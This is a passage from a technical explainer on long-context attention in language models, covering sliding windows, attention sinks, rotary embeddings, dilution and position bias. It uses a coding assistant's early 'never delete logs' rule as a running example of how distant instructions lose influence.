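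The method doesn't let a model use tokens that have left the cache. Xiao and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2 7B about earlier lines of a text while its cache held only the first four tokens and the latest 2,044. It answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 back. A coding assistant run this way would keep writing fluently after the rule about logs had left the cache.

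An operator could protect the rule by keeping the whole system prompt in the cache, but this would leave less room for recent text. On NarrativeQA, a test with questions about long stories, Llama 2 7B scored 11.6 when the cache held the first four tokens and the 3,496 most recent ones. It scored 18.2 when the cache held the first 1,750 tokens and the 1,750 most recent ones. Xiao and colleagues think the lower score came from losing information at the start of the prompt.

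Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, show that short tests can miss such losses. They limited attention in existing models to 64 tokens, including four attention sinks, without further training. On average, the models kept 99% of their scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on school mathematics problems that require written solutions fell from 75.6% to zero, and reached only 41.7% with 512 tokens.

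The other repair is to train the model with a dedicated attention sink. Xiao and colleagues tried this in models with 160 million parameters by placing the same learned token at the start of every training text. The resulting model reached its normal perplexity of 18.0 when it attended only to that token and the latest 1,023 tokens. Without the learned token, its perplexity rose to 1,235.

Some newer models build the sink into the softmax, as a learned number b for each head:

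weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^b + Σₖ e^(sₖ))

Here sⱼ is the attention score of token j, and the sum runs over the tokens in the window. In the two-token example, the scores at "delete" and "logs" were 0 and 0.707. With b = 2, their weights fall to 0.10 and 0.19, and the remaining 71% goes to no token. Because b is a model parameter rather than a token, it can't drop out of the window. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) credits this kind of sink with a large improvement in hybrid models, which then matched or beat versions with full attention in every layer.

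Models trained with a sliding window from the start don't necessarily collapse without such fixes. Mistral 7B still retrieved nearby numbers in 32,000-token prompts, even though the start of the text was far outside its window.

### A distant rule in a hybrid model

Gemma 4 12B has eight repeating blocks, each with five windowed layers followed by one full-attention layer, so the full-attention layers are 6, 12 and so on up to 48. Suppose the coding assistant runs on this model, with the rule about logs near token 100 and the command 100,000 tokens later.

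When the model first reads the system prompt, layers 1 to 5 combine the words of the rule with the words around them. Layer 6 turns the result into keys and values and stores them for the rest of the session. When the assistant is about to write the command, layers 1 to 5 can attend directly only to the latest 1,024 tokens, which might contain the error message about the full disk. Information from older tokens can pass forward from one layer to the next, but over five layers this reaches back only about 5,100 tokens, so the query in layer 6 depends entirely on fairly recent text.

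If that query matches the rule's key, a head in layer 6 copies the stored value to the current token's residual stream, where layers 7 to 11 can use it. If it doesn't match, layer 12 and the later full-attention layers can still match the key with new queries. A match in a later layer leaves less computation for working out what the rule implies, and a match in layer 48 leaves only that layer's feed-forward network.

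The windowed layers could not carry the rule to the command by themselves, because all 40 together have a nominal reach of 40,960 tokens, less than half the distance. They can help over the last part of it. A token that the assistant wrote 500 tokens before the command may receive information about the rule through layer 6, and the command can then get it from that token in layer 7.

*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) argues that even one full-attention layer can, in principle, be enough to carry the information that a recall task needs. In practice, the same few layers must handle every use of distant text. Dilution also remains a problem in these layers, because the rule competes with 100,000 other tokens, whereas a windowed layer attends to at most 1,024.

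### Designs in released models

The next table lists design choices that developers of open models have published. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The ratios and encodings for Gemma 4 come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the window sizes come from Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search, and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model from Meta that runs on consumer hardware.

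| Model | Window (tokens) | Windowed to full layers | Encoding in windowed layers | Encoding in full-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 4,096 | all windowed | RoPE | – |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 4,096 | 1:1 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE, base 10,000 |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1,024 | 5:1 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE, base 1 million |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2026) | 512 | 4:1 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE on a quarter of pairs, base 1 million |
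| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 512 | 5:1 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE on a quarter of pairs, base 1 million |
| Gemma 4 12B, 26B and 31B (2026) | 1,024 | 5:1 | RoPE, base 10,000 | RoPE on a quarter of pairs, base 1 million |
| ZGCM-1 (September 2026) | 128 | 27:5 | RoPE on a third of coordinates | RoPE on a third of coordinates |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (October 2026) | 2,048 | 3:1 | RoPE, base 500,000 | NoPE |

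Muse Glimmer's ratio of windowed to full-attention layers is uncertain. The report's text gives 3:1, but its summary table gives 2:1. 3:1 seems more likely because the model's 52 layers divide evenly into groups of four but not into groups of three.

Mistral AI dropped the window in version 0.2 of Mistral 7B and raised the context length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Google kept windows but made them smaller and used them in more layers. In its tests for Gemma 3, even seven windowed layers per full-attention layer hardly changed perplexity, although perplexity is a poor measure of how well a model uses distant text. Smaller windows also reduce the maximum distance over which windowed layers can carry information. In ZGCM-1, the 27 windowed layers together reach at most 3,456 tokens, so nearly all use of distant text depends on the other five layers.

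Windowed and full-attention layers often need different position encodings. In Gemma 3, the windowed layers can keep the old base of 10,000 because they never span distances of more than 1,024 tokens. Google raised the base only in the full-attention layers, and only these needed interpolation when it extended the model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Gemma 4 leaves three quarters of the dimension pairs in its full-attention layers unrotated, so their contribution to the attention score depends on content, not distance. Muse Glimmer removes rotation from its full-attention layers entirely and relies on the windowed layers for information about token order.

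Among other open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 both use windows of only 128 tokens, according to Liu, He and Qiu (2026) in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*. They describe Llama 4 as mixing rotary layers, which are limited to a window on long texts, with NoPE layers, which can still attend to the whole text. SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, leaves rotary embeddings out of every fourth layer.

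Models can also save memory without windows. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 combine full attention with linear attention, a recurrent method that replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size running summary. DeepSeek V4 uses compressed attention, which stores a shortened version of earlier keys and values. Other models share keys and values among several heads. Qwen2.5-7B does this and uses full attention in every layer. Kannekanti and colleagues found that it needed 3.5 GiB of cache for 64,000 tokens, seven times as much as Mistral 7B, but it found the hidden number in all 60 trials at lengths up to 32,000 tokens.

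Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published which attention layers or position encodings their leading closed models use. A ranking of models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* leaves even the parameter count blank for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google designed Gemma 3, which uses sliding windows, alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI used them in gpt-oss, so both companies may well use them in their closed models too. But when one of these closed models fails to follow an early instruction, outsiders can't tell how many of its layers could attend directly to it.

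## What mathematics says about rotary embeddings at long distance

Rotary embeddings are often said to make attention fade with distance. The claim goes back to RoFormer, the 2021 paper by Su and colleagues that introduced the method and gave this fading as a reason for its choice of rotation speeds. If the claim held for every query and key, a full-attention layer would struggle to attend to the rule about logs from 100,000 tokens away, however well the query matched it.

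Su and colleagues derived an upper limit on the score. For a given distance, draw an arrow of length one for each coordinate pair, turned by the angle that the pair covers over that distance, and let |Sⱼ| be the length of the sum of the first j arrows. A second set of arrows, hₖ, holds the content. The length of hₖ is the product of the lengths of the query and the key in pair k, and its direction is the angle between them. After the last pair, h is zero. Before the division by √d, the limit is

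|score| ≤ maxₖ |hₖ₊₁ − hₖ| · (|S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_{d/2}|)

At distance zero all the unit arrows point the same way, so |Sⱼ| equals j. At longer distances they point in different directions and partly cancel, so the limit tends to fall. But the limit can be far above the score, so the score can rise, fall or stay level as the limit falls. For example, if 64 pairs each contribute 1 at distance zero, the score is 64 and the limit is 2,080.

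The attention score falls with distance in one special case, when the query and key are identical and equally strong in every pair of dimensions. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the score is 67% of its value at distance zero when the tokens are ten apart, 48% at 100 and 16% at 1,000.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) object in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that this case assumes a query and key that are already aligned at distance zero. If they start out misaligned, rotation can align them. For any query and any distance r, whether one token or 100,000, they construct a key whose score is highest at exactly r by rotating each part of the query by the angle that RoPE will undo at that distance. They also prove that when queries and keys are independent random vectors, the average score is zero at every distance.

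The second proof uses random vectors, which don't match to begin with, so it rules out universal fading but doesn't show that a good match survives. Whether a match survives depends on which pairs carry it. At a base of 500,000, ten of the 64 pairs turn by less than 90° over 100,000 tokens, so an aligned match in those pairs still raises the score. At a base of 10,000, every pair turns by more than 90°. A head that spreads its match evenly over all pairs would lose nearly all of it at either base.

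Trained models don't seem to use all the rotary pairs evenly. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's queries and keys are largest in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, while a few heads use the fastest pairs to attend to the previous token, whatever it contains. They prove that a RoPE head can put nearly all its weight on the previous token and that a head with no positional encoding (NoPE) can't, since it gives repeated copies of a token the same score. In their account, models use fast pairs mainly for position and slow pairs mainly for content. Chiang and Yogatama, in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, link rotation to low use of some dimensions in long-distance retrieval. Chen, Lv and colleagues, in *HoPE*, report that models learn to favour nearby tokens only locally, and that attention over the text as a whole follows a U-shaped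 pattern.

### How rotation can reverse a preference

Rotation affects the scores of different keys differently, so it can change which key gets the higher score. If it lowered every competing key's score by the same amount, it would do little harm, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Suppose the query before the command should prefer the key for "never delete logs" to the key for an unrelated line. Its preference is the first key's score minus the second's, with both keys at distance m:

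D(m) = 0.6 cos(m) + 0.5 cos(0.001m)

The first term comes from the fastest pair, which turns one radian per token, and the second comes from a slow pair. At distance 0 the preference is 1.1. At distance 3 it is 0.6 × (−0.99) + 0.5 × 1.00, or about −0.09, so the unrelated line gets the higher score even though neither key's content has changed. This reversal occurs at 19 of the first 100 distances.

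Cutting the fast term from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the preference at distance 3 to 0.10 and prevents reversals before distance 644. By then the slow term has shrunk enough for the fast term to outweigh it at some distances. The wrong key scores higher at every distance between about 2,500 and 3,785 tokens because the slow term is strongly negative there, with its lowest point near 3,142. Removing the fast term altogether would only delay the first reversal to about 1,571 tokens.

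A larger base makes the slow pair turn more slowly. If the pair turned 50 times more slowly, the version with a fast term of 0.4 would have no reversals until about 32,000 tokens. But moving a key by one token would change the slow term by at most 0.00001, instead of 0.0005. The head would depend even more on the fast term to tell neighbouring positions apart, and a strong fast term caused the reversal at distance 3.

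Barbero and colleagues prove a related result for a head with a single rotating pair. In a long enough text, such a head can't reliably put nearly all its weight on a target token at every possible position, since the pair eventually turns to almost any angle. They propose leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, as Gemma 4 now does with three quarters of the pairs in its full-attention layers. With this change, the preference in the example would become 0.4 cos(m) + 0.5, which never falls below 0.1. Wu and colleagues add that unrotated pairs give no information about order and help only if their content favours the right key.

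### What happens as texts grow longer

In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to heads with many pairs. They prove that as the text grows, a head stops favouring near positions over much farther ones, and a key that scores higher than another at one distance may score lower at a different distance. The probability of each failure approaches 0.5.

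The figure of 0.5 arises because a cosine is negative for half of each turn. Once every pair has turned many times, the preference between two keys is negative about as often as it is positive, whatever its value at distance zero. In the example, this takes one full turn of the slow pair, about 6,283 tokens. Over that range, the wrong key scores higher at about half of all distances, whether the fast term is 0.6 or 0.4. Similarly, when all the angles are thoroughly mixed, a key is as likely to score higher at a far distance as at a near one.

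Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay the same when a key moves to another position or when a different key replaces it. Rounding can produce such ties even when the exact scores differ slightly. A larger base makes different tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder to distinguish, so no base preserves both properties. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* reaches a similar conclusion about slowing the rotation to extend a model's context. Slower rotation helps when the relevant distances grow with the text, but can fail when they stay fixed, as when a task depends on the word just before a target.

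The rule about logs is far away, so attention to it would not suffer, and might even improve, if the model lost its preference for nearby tokens. Losing a consistent preference for relevant tokens would be much worse.

How soon this happens depends on the slowest pairs. At a base of 500,000, the slowest pair takes 2.6 million tokens to complete one turn, more than most current models accept. The 0.5 limit therefore describes texts longer than these models' context windows. Within those windows, the failure rate depends on how strongly the models' queries and keys use each pair.

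According to Wu and colleagues, the bell-curve approximation that Du and colleagues use assumes that no single pair dominates the score. But in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found one slow pair that accounted for 92% of the total squared strength of the score differences between keys. That pair turns by only 31° over 32,768 tokens, and its contribution varied far less than that of a fast pair of equal strength would. Preferences carried by this pair should be much more stable than the theory suggests, although the measurement covers only one layer.

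Wu and colleagues also derive their own version of the 0.5 limit and point out a gap in the proof. It requires the distribution of scores to approach a normal distribution as the text grows, but a sum of a fixed number of cosines is bounded, unlike a normally distributed variable. They therefore treat the limit as conditional.

Du and colleagues also analysed models with many heads and layers, and concluded that the limitations remain. They suggest that future models may need new ways of encoding position and order.

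### The trade-off in trained models

Wu and colleagues start from the queries and keys of a trained model, which lets them allow for unequal pairs. They measure two kinds of failure. Semantic reversal is the share of distances at which the preference D(m) is negative, after a positive value at distance zero. Positional insensitivity means that moving a key by one token hardly changes its score. With S(m) for the score at distance m and U for the overall strength of the head's pairs for that query and key, the change is

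g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U

and the head is insensitive where g(m) is below a chosen threshold. Dividing by U stops a head from appearing more sensitive merely because its queries and keys are larger.

In a long enough text, a head must either exceed the tolerated rate of reversals or become insensitive to single-token shifts. In the proof, a rotary pair counts as fast if it turns often enough within the text for its contributions to average out to nearly zero. The other pairs turn so slowly that their effect on neighbouring positions shrinks as the text grows. To stay sensitive, a head must therefore put at least a certain share of its strength in the fast pairs, and that minimum grows with the text. But a larger share makes the head's preference between two keys fluctuate more, which raises the minimum rate of reversals until it exceeds the tolerated rate.

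The result holds for one fully rotary head with fixed queries and keys, and it applies both requirements to the same comparison between two keys. The distribution of scores must also stay close to a bell curve, and the tolerated rate of reversals must be below the bound. The head may still fail on texts below the limit.

Wu and colleagues give a formula for a length at which the limit is guaranteed to apply, and with realistic settings that length is very long. For 64 pairs and a base of one million, as in Qwen3-8B, it is about 5 billion tokens at the precision they use to check part of the theory. With looser settings that they fitted to measurements, and which the proof doesn't cover, it would be about 5 million. The limit could apply sooner if a task required extreme sensitivity to position, but the theorem doesn't show that current models have reached it.

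To find out which failure matters more in practice, Wu and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, with inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. They recorded queries and keys while the models worked on 2,211 examples, then recalculated the scores at other distances without changing the content. For each model, they ranked the settings once by how stable the model's preferences were and once by how sensitive it was to position, then compared the two rankings.

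Reasoning tasks mostly ranked worse on stability, and tasks that required finding one of several keys ranked worse on position. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.66. They differed sharply on three settings where the task was to find the item just before or after a target in a list. For Qwen, these three settings had the weakest stability relative to position, but for Llama they fell between ranks 34 and 38. The ranks are relative, so they don't show how many wrong answers either failure caused.

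Wu and colleagues tested this more directly with the training-free changes mentioned earlier. In 5% or 10% of the heads, they weakened the fast pairs or stopped their rotation when stability seemed to be the problem, and strengthened the fast pairs when position seemed to be the problem. At least one variant improved accuracy in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. The table shows the largest gain for each model and the results on the setting with the most questions.

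| Model and task | Questions | Original accuracy | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, counting objects, 16,000 tokens | 25 | 4% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring list item, 3,000 tokens | 12 | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, finding a conversation topic | 150 | 58% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finding a conversation topic | 150 | 74% | 80% |

The 20-point gain is five more correct answers, and the 25-point gain is three. Wu and colleagues tried several variants on the same questions and reported the best, without checking it on new questions, so chance probably accounts for some of the gains. Only five of Qwen's 31 improvements exceeded eight points. The topic results are more convincing because they come from 150 questions and both models improved when the fast pairs became stronger.

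The changes could also greatly reduce accuracy. On the topic task, Llama's accuracy rose to 80% when the fast pairs were 1.5 times as strong, but fell to 35% at twice the strength and to zero at 2.5 times. The diagnosis was also sometimes unhelpful: it put Qwen's three neighbouring-item settings in the group where the fast pairs should be weaker, but none of the variants improved any of them.

Models can make errors about neighbouring items even at short distances. *The Position Curse* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet. Whatever causes this mistake over two lines may also cause it over 16,000 tokens.

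### How large the base has to be

If slow rotation protects a match, a given context length should need a minimum base. The derivation in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* compares a key that resembles the query with a random one. It assumes that all coordinates of queries and keys are independent and equally spread, and that the similar key is the query plus some noise. The average advantage of the similar key is then proportional to

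cos(mθ₀) + cos(mθ₁) + … + cos(mθ_{d/2−1})

This is the sum that fell to 67%, 48% and 16% in the example of an evenly spread match. The base is large enough for a given context length if the sum never falls below zero at any distance within that length. With 64 pairs and a base of 10,000, the contribution of the slow pairs falls to zero near 6,000 tokens, and fluctuations from the fast pairs push the sum below zero at some shorter distances.

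Models such as Gemma 7B don't fit the assumption of equal strength, because their queries and keys are strongest in the slow pairs. They may keep a useful preference for similar tokens at distances where the formula predicts none. The bound is therefore weaker evidence for the exact length at which a particular model will fail than for the risk that a small base poses to retrieval.

Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, proposes a simpler minimum. The slowest pair should not complete a full turn within the context length L, which requires

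base > L / 2π

For a window of 131,072 tokens, this gives a minimum base of about 20,900, and for 10 million tokens about 1.6 million. Liu presents the minimum as necessary for telling positions apart. But Barbero and colleagues use the fact that a pair turning by one radian per token never returns to exactly the same angle, so positions remain mathematically distinct even below the minimum, though the model loses a single slow signal that identifies the approximate distance. Llama 4 Scout's base of 500,000 is well below the 1.6 million that its window would require, but its NoPE layers handle the longest distances.

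Liu also derives a stricter minimum that rises with the number of layers, arguing that small misalignments multiply across layers. This assumes that information depends on a long-distance match in every layer. But RoPE rotates new queries and keys in each layer, and once one head has copied the rule about logs to the current token, later layers don't need another long-distance comparison.

Numerical precision limits how large the base can be, because with a very large one the slowest pairs turn too little per token to register. Many models use a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. At a base of 500,000, the cosine of the slowest pair rounds to exactly 1 in this format for the first 25,000 tokens. The sine still changes, but around 100,000 tokens its rounded value changes only about once every 400 tokens. Calculating the angles at higher precision can avoid some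 of this error.

Liu concludes that models face a hard precision barrier beyond one million tokens, whatever their architecture or training. But LongRoPE models have found a hidden number in two million tokens, which is evidence against so strict a barrier. Finding a number doesn't require the slow pairs to separate neighbouring tokens, and the faster pairs can still separate them. Liu also reports that the successes and failures of LLaMA, Mistral and DeepSeek models match the predicted range of bases. These models also differ in training data, size and architecture, however, so the comparison can't show that the base caused their different results.

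### From one head to a whole model

Most of these proofs fix the queries and keys of one head in one layer and vary only the distance. A semantic reversal compares two keys at the same distance, but two tokens in a real text never share a position. For example, the key for the rule about logs is 100,000 tokens back, while its competitors are at many other distances. A calculated reversal therefore shows that position can change a head's preference, but it doesn't show that the head would choose the wrong token in that text.

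A whole model also has many heads that could find the rule. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, with different queries and keys. If one head loses its preference at a given distance, another may keep it, and one successful copy can be enough for the layers above. Training can strengthen the heads that work at the distances in the training texts.

Effects that build up across layers can also favour distant text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses several layers of attention together and finds that the causal mask gives the start of the text growing influence with depth, which counteracts the fading within individual layers. A rule in a system prompt may benefit because the prompt comes at the start, but extra influence for early tokens doesn't ensure that the model picks out the right instruction among them.

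Current models' performance limits how much the proofs can explain. *The Position Curse* describes models as almost perfectly accurate at finding a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens. Any reversals in individual heads therefore don't generally stop capable models from retrieving a clearly marked fact. They could still matter when the match is weak, as it may be when a model has to connect an error message about a full disk to an earlier rule about logs.

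The long-distance results don't apply to hybrid models such as Muse Glimmer, which use rotation only in their windowed layers. If such a model failed to follow a rule 100,000 tokens back, rotary angles at that distance could not be the cause.

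## What mathematics says about windows and crowded contexts

Dilution could still cause such a failure, because it depends on the number of tokens and their scores, whatever the position encoding. Suppose that the key for the rule about logs scores a points higher than each of n competing keys, which all have the same score. The softmax then gives the rule

weight = e^a / (e^a + n)

If the rule's attention score is 7 points higher than each competitor's, the rule gets e^7, or about 1,097, times as much attention as each of them. That is about half of the total attention when there are 1,000 competitors, and about 1% when there are 100,000.

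| Competing tokens | Weight with an advantage of 7 | Advantage needed to keep 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.9% | 9.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 13.9 |

To keep the same share of attention, a key needs another 2.3 points of advantage (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the number of competitors grows tenfold, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens requires 4.6 more points. In a layer with a window of 1,024 tokens, the number of competitors stops growing once the window is full, and a key inside the window with an advantage of 7 points keeps about 52% of the attention however long the text becomes.

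The effect of a crowded context depends on its content as well as its length, because real competitors have different scores and each counts in proportion to e^score. A token of routine output that scores 5 points below the typical competitor counts for less than a hundredth as much, so 100,000 such tokens dilute the rule about as much as 670 typical ones. Similar instructions, or earlier discussion of deleting files, would dilute it far more.

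*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that if a head's weights are fixed and its input vectors have limited length, its scores are bounded, so it can't keep nearly all its attention on one token as the text grows. If one token's score could exceed the others' by at most 12, for example, that token would get at most half of the attention when competing with 163,000 others. But the paper notes that this dilution doesn't necessarily change what a layer computes. If the competing tokens contribute almost nothing to the head's output, the output shrinks but keeps its direction, and a later normalisation step can restore its size.

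A whole system prompt loses attention in the same way. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if all tokens have similar scores on average, a fixed block at the start gets a share of attention equal to its share of the text. A 500-token system prompt would get 5% of the attention at 10,000 tokens and 0.5% at 100,000. The paper measured attention to such a block as the model generated text and found roughly this decline.

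### Scaling scores with the logarithm of length

Since the advantage needed grows with the logarithm of length, one remedy is to multiply all attention scores by s · ln n, where s is a constant. An advantage of a points then becomes s · a · ln n, and the weight becomes

weight = n^(sa) / (n^(sa) + n)

As the text grows, the weight approaches 100% if s · a is above 1, but still falls towards zero if it is below 1. If s is set so that scores are unchanged at 1,000 tokens, a key with an advantage of 7 gets 52% of the attention among 1,000 competitors and 54% among 100,000. A key with an advantage of 6 falls from 29% to 18%, whereas without scaling it would fall to 0.4%. Scaling can't help if an unrelated key scores higher than the rule, because it increases the unrelated key's lead too.

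*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this scaling and tested it on translation. The scaling significantly improved results when models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens translated longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same lengths. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derive the logarithm from a simplified model. In this model, weaker scaling gives all tokens nearly the same vector, while stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself, so attention no longer moves information between tokens.

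They see this as a justification for YaRN's score scaling, although YaRN's formula differs. YaRN multiplies scores by 1.63 when extending a model's context from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens, while scaling with the logarithm of length would multiply them by 1.33.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a full-attention model's accuracy with and without logarithmic scaling on three tasks: finding one hidden item, finding the right item among several similar ones, and following a chain of variable assignments.

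| Length (tokens) | One item | Several items | Variable chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, unscaled | 99% | 92% | 17% |
| 16,000, scaled | 100% | 98% | 19% |
| 32,000, unscaled | 75% | 4% | 5% |
| 32,000, scaled | 100% | 97% | 18% |
| 64,000, unscaled | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 64,000, scaled | 100% | 83% | 21% |

Both versions used the same type of position encoding, so the encoding alone can't explain the failures at 64,000 tokens. Scaling almost fully restored the model's ability to find items, which suggests that dilution was the main problem in that task. Tracing variable chains stayed hard even at 16,000 tokens, so something else limited performance there.

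*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) also attributes failures in retrieving documents from contexts of around a million tokens to dilution. Besides logarithmic scaling, it considers selecting a shortlist of documents and attending only to those. This reduces n, but a relevant document that misses the shortlist gets no attention.

According to *AdaRoPE* (2026), a single scaling factor can't suit every head, because heads differ in how they should respond to length. For example, a head that looks up one fact needs to concentrate its attention, while one that summarises the topic may need to keep it spread out.

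### How far stacked windows carry information

Windows limit dilution, but information from outside the window then has to travel through intermediate tokens. In 2025 Guangxuan Xiao argued that this information's useful reach is much shorter than the nominal reach, which is the number of layers times the window size. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises his conclusion that averaging and residual connections limit the useful reach to the order of one window, regardless of depth.

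*LT2* (2026) sets out the mathematics. It first ignores residual connections and assumes that every layer spreads its attention evenly over its window of w tokens. Each layer then moves information forward by between 0 and w − 1 tokens. Over L layers, the total distances approach a bell curve, and *LT2* puts the effective reach at about

0.58 · w · √L

This formula gives only the width of the curve. The centre moves back by about half a window per layer. With 100 layers and windows of 100 tokens, the curve is about 580 tokens wide, but its centre is nearly 5,000 tokens back. Averaging alone therefore doesn't keep information nearby, but it does dilute it, since no single token would supply more than about 0.14% of the result.

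The residual connection is what shortens the reach. It carries each token's own vector up to the next layer, and attention adds only a small amount from other tokens. *LT2* represents this as a mixture in which a share α comes from the token itself and 1 − α comes from attention, with α typically between 0.9 and 0.99. Information from d tokens back needs at least d/w hops, and each hop multiplies its influence by 1 − α. If influence below a threshold ε counts as negligible, this gives

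useful reach ≈ w · ln(1/ε) / ln(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0.95 and a threshold of 1%, the reach is about 1.5 windows at any depth.

The claim about depth is too strong, because the formula leaves out the number of routes. In a model with 48 windowed layers, two hops can happen in any of 1,128 pairs of layers. With a window of 1,024 tokens and α = 0.95, adding up all the routes gives an average distance of about 1,230 tokens, and more than 99% of the influence comes from the latest four windows. The average distance grows in proportion to depth, but it is only 2.5% of the nominal reach of 49,000 tokens. Under these assumptions, the useful reach is a few windows, so Xiao's main point holds.

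The rule about logs would need 25 hops through Mistral 7B's 32 layers. There are 3.4 million ways to choose the 25 layers, but even counting all of them, the rule's influence would be about 10⁻²⁶.

These calculations assume that attention ignores content. A trained head can put most of its weight on one important token instead of averaging over thousands, and a feed-forward network can amplify a weak signal. *Stacking SWA Notes*, a summary of Xiao's post, adds that the task determines how small an influence can be before it no longer matters.

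DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether trained models can pass information in this way. They limited five models to a cache of 512 tokens, without further training, and placed a secret code in the text. The models kept the keys and values of later tokens, computed while the code was still in the cache. At the end, each model had to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

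When the code had just become inaccessible, accuracy was 100% for Muse Glimmer, 97% for Mistral 7B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 47% and 32% for two small Qwen models. In a harder version, the prompt began with an instruction identifying the marker that would come before the code, followed by at least 512 tokens of filler, then the marker and the code. When the code had also left the cache, by up to 256 tokens, Muse Glimmer averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, while the others stayed close to chance.

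Some models can therefore use information from beyond the window, even though the test did not train them to do so. The two best models normally use sliding windows, but they also differ from the others in size and training. The codes were at most about one and a half windows from the end, and the instructions a few windows, so the results are compatible with a useful reach of a few windows. They also fit Kannekanti and colleagues' finding that Mistral could not reproduce a five-digit number from outside its window, since choosing among four candidates requires much less information than reproducing the number.

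Full-attention layers change the conclusion because they can bring information from any distance in one hop. In the simplified model with α = 0.95, the rule's influence then falls by a factor of 20 for that hop instead of 20²⁵, although dilution still applies. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that starts with a full-attention layer and adds another after every three windowed layers, so each windowed layer receives information from the whole preceding text. This design still performed worse than using full attention in every layer until the developers increased the windowed layers' capacity by giving them more key and value heads and making the heads larger.

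### Early, middle and recent tokens

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* explains why the causal mask favours early tokens by tracing influence backwards through the layers. The last token takes information from earlier tokens, which took theirs from still earlier ones in the layer below. Because the mask blocks information from later tokens, the average source moves closer to the start with each added layer. If attention is spread evenly over a context of 100,000 tokens, the average source is at position 50,000 after one layer, 25,000 after two and about 100 after ten.

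The paper proves that as the number of layers grows without limit, all influence ends up at the first token. The proof leaves out residual connections and feed-forward networks and assumes that the weights stay bounded. The proof also covers sliding windows, which slow this shift toward the first token but don't stop it.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections to the calculation, and these preserve the influence of recent tokens. The next table applies both calculations to "never delete logs" and shows how much each word influences the result at "logs" if attention is even. In the last row, half of each token's vector comes from the residual connection and half from attention.

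| Calculation | never | delete | logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Three layers, attention only | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Three layers, half residual | 45.3% | 25.1% | 29.6% |

The last row is U-shaped, with the least influence in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the mask shifts influence toward early tokens, while stronger residual connections and any position encoding that gives nearby keys more weight shift it toward recent ones. The combination was usually U-shaped in the models they studied, though they don't claim it always is. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, including residual connections in the prediction reduced the average gap between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09.

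The strength of the distance effect determines where the balance lies. For ALiBi's distance penalty with slope m, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds that influence after t layers peaks at a distance of about

t / (e^m − 1)

With 32 layers, this gives 49 tokens for a slope of 1/2 and about 8,200 for a slope of 1/256. More layers move the peak towards the start, and a steeper slope moves it towards the end. The paper derives a similar but much weaker effect for rotary embeddings. That result assumes that the model uses only slow pairs, queries and keys start out nearly aligned, and each pair turns by at most half a circle over the text. When those conditions fail, rotary scores don't have to fall with distance, as the previous section explained.

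Training data can also create the U-shape. The paper trained small attention-only networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight. When the answers were spread evenly over the list, deeper networks favoured the start, and accuracy did not dip in the middle. A dip appeared when the training answers were always at the first or last position. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, but those with only a causal mask learned to favour just the start.

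Both theories describe average influence, and we can infer little from them about a token that matches a query unusually well. They predict that a rule in the system prompt has an advantage over one that a user adds halfway through a long session, although attention sinks may account for much of the influence of early tokens.

### How a prompt's influence fades

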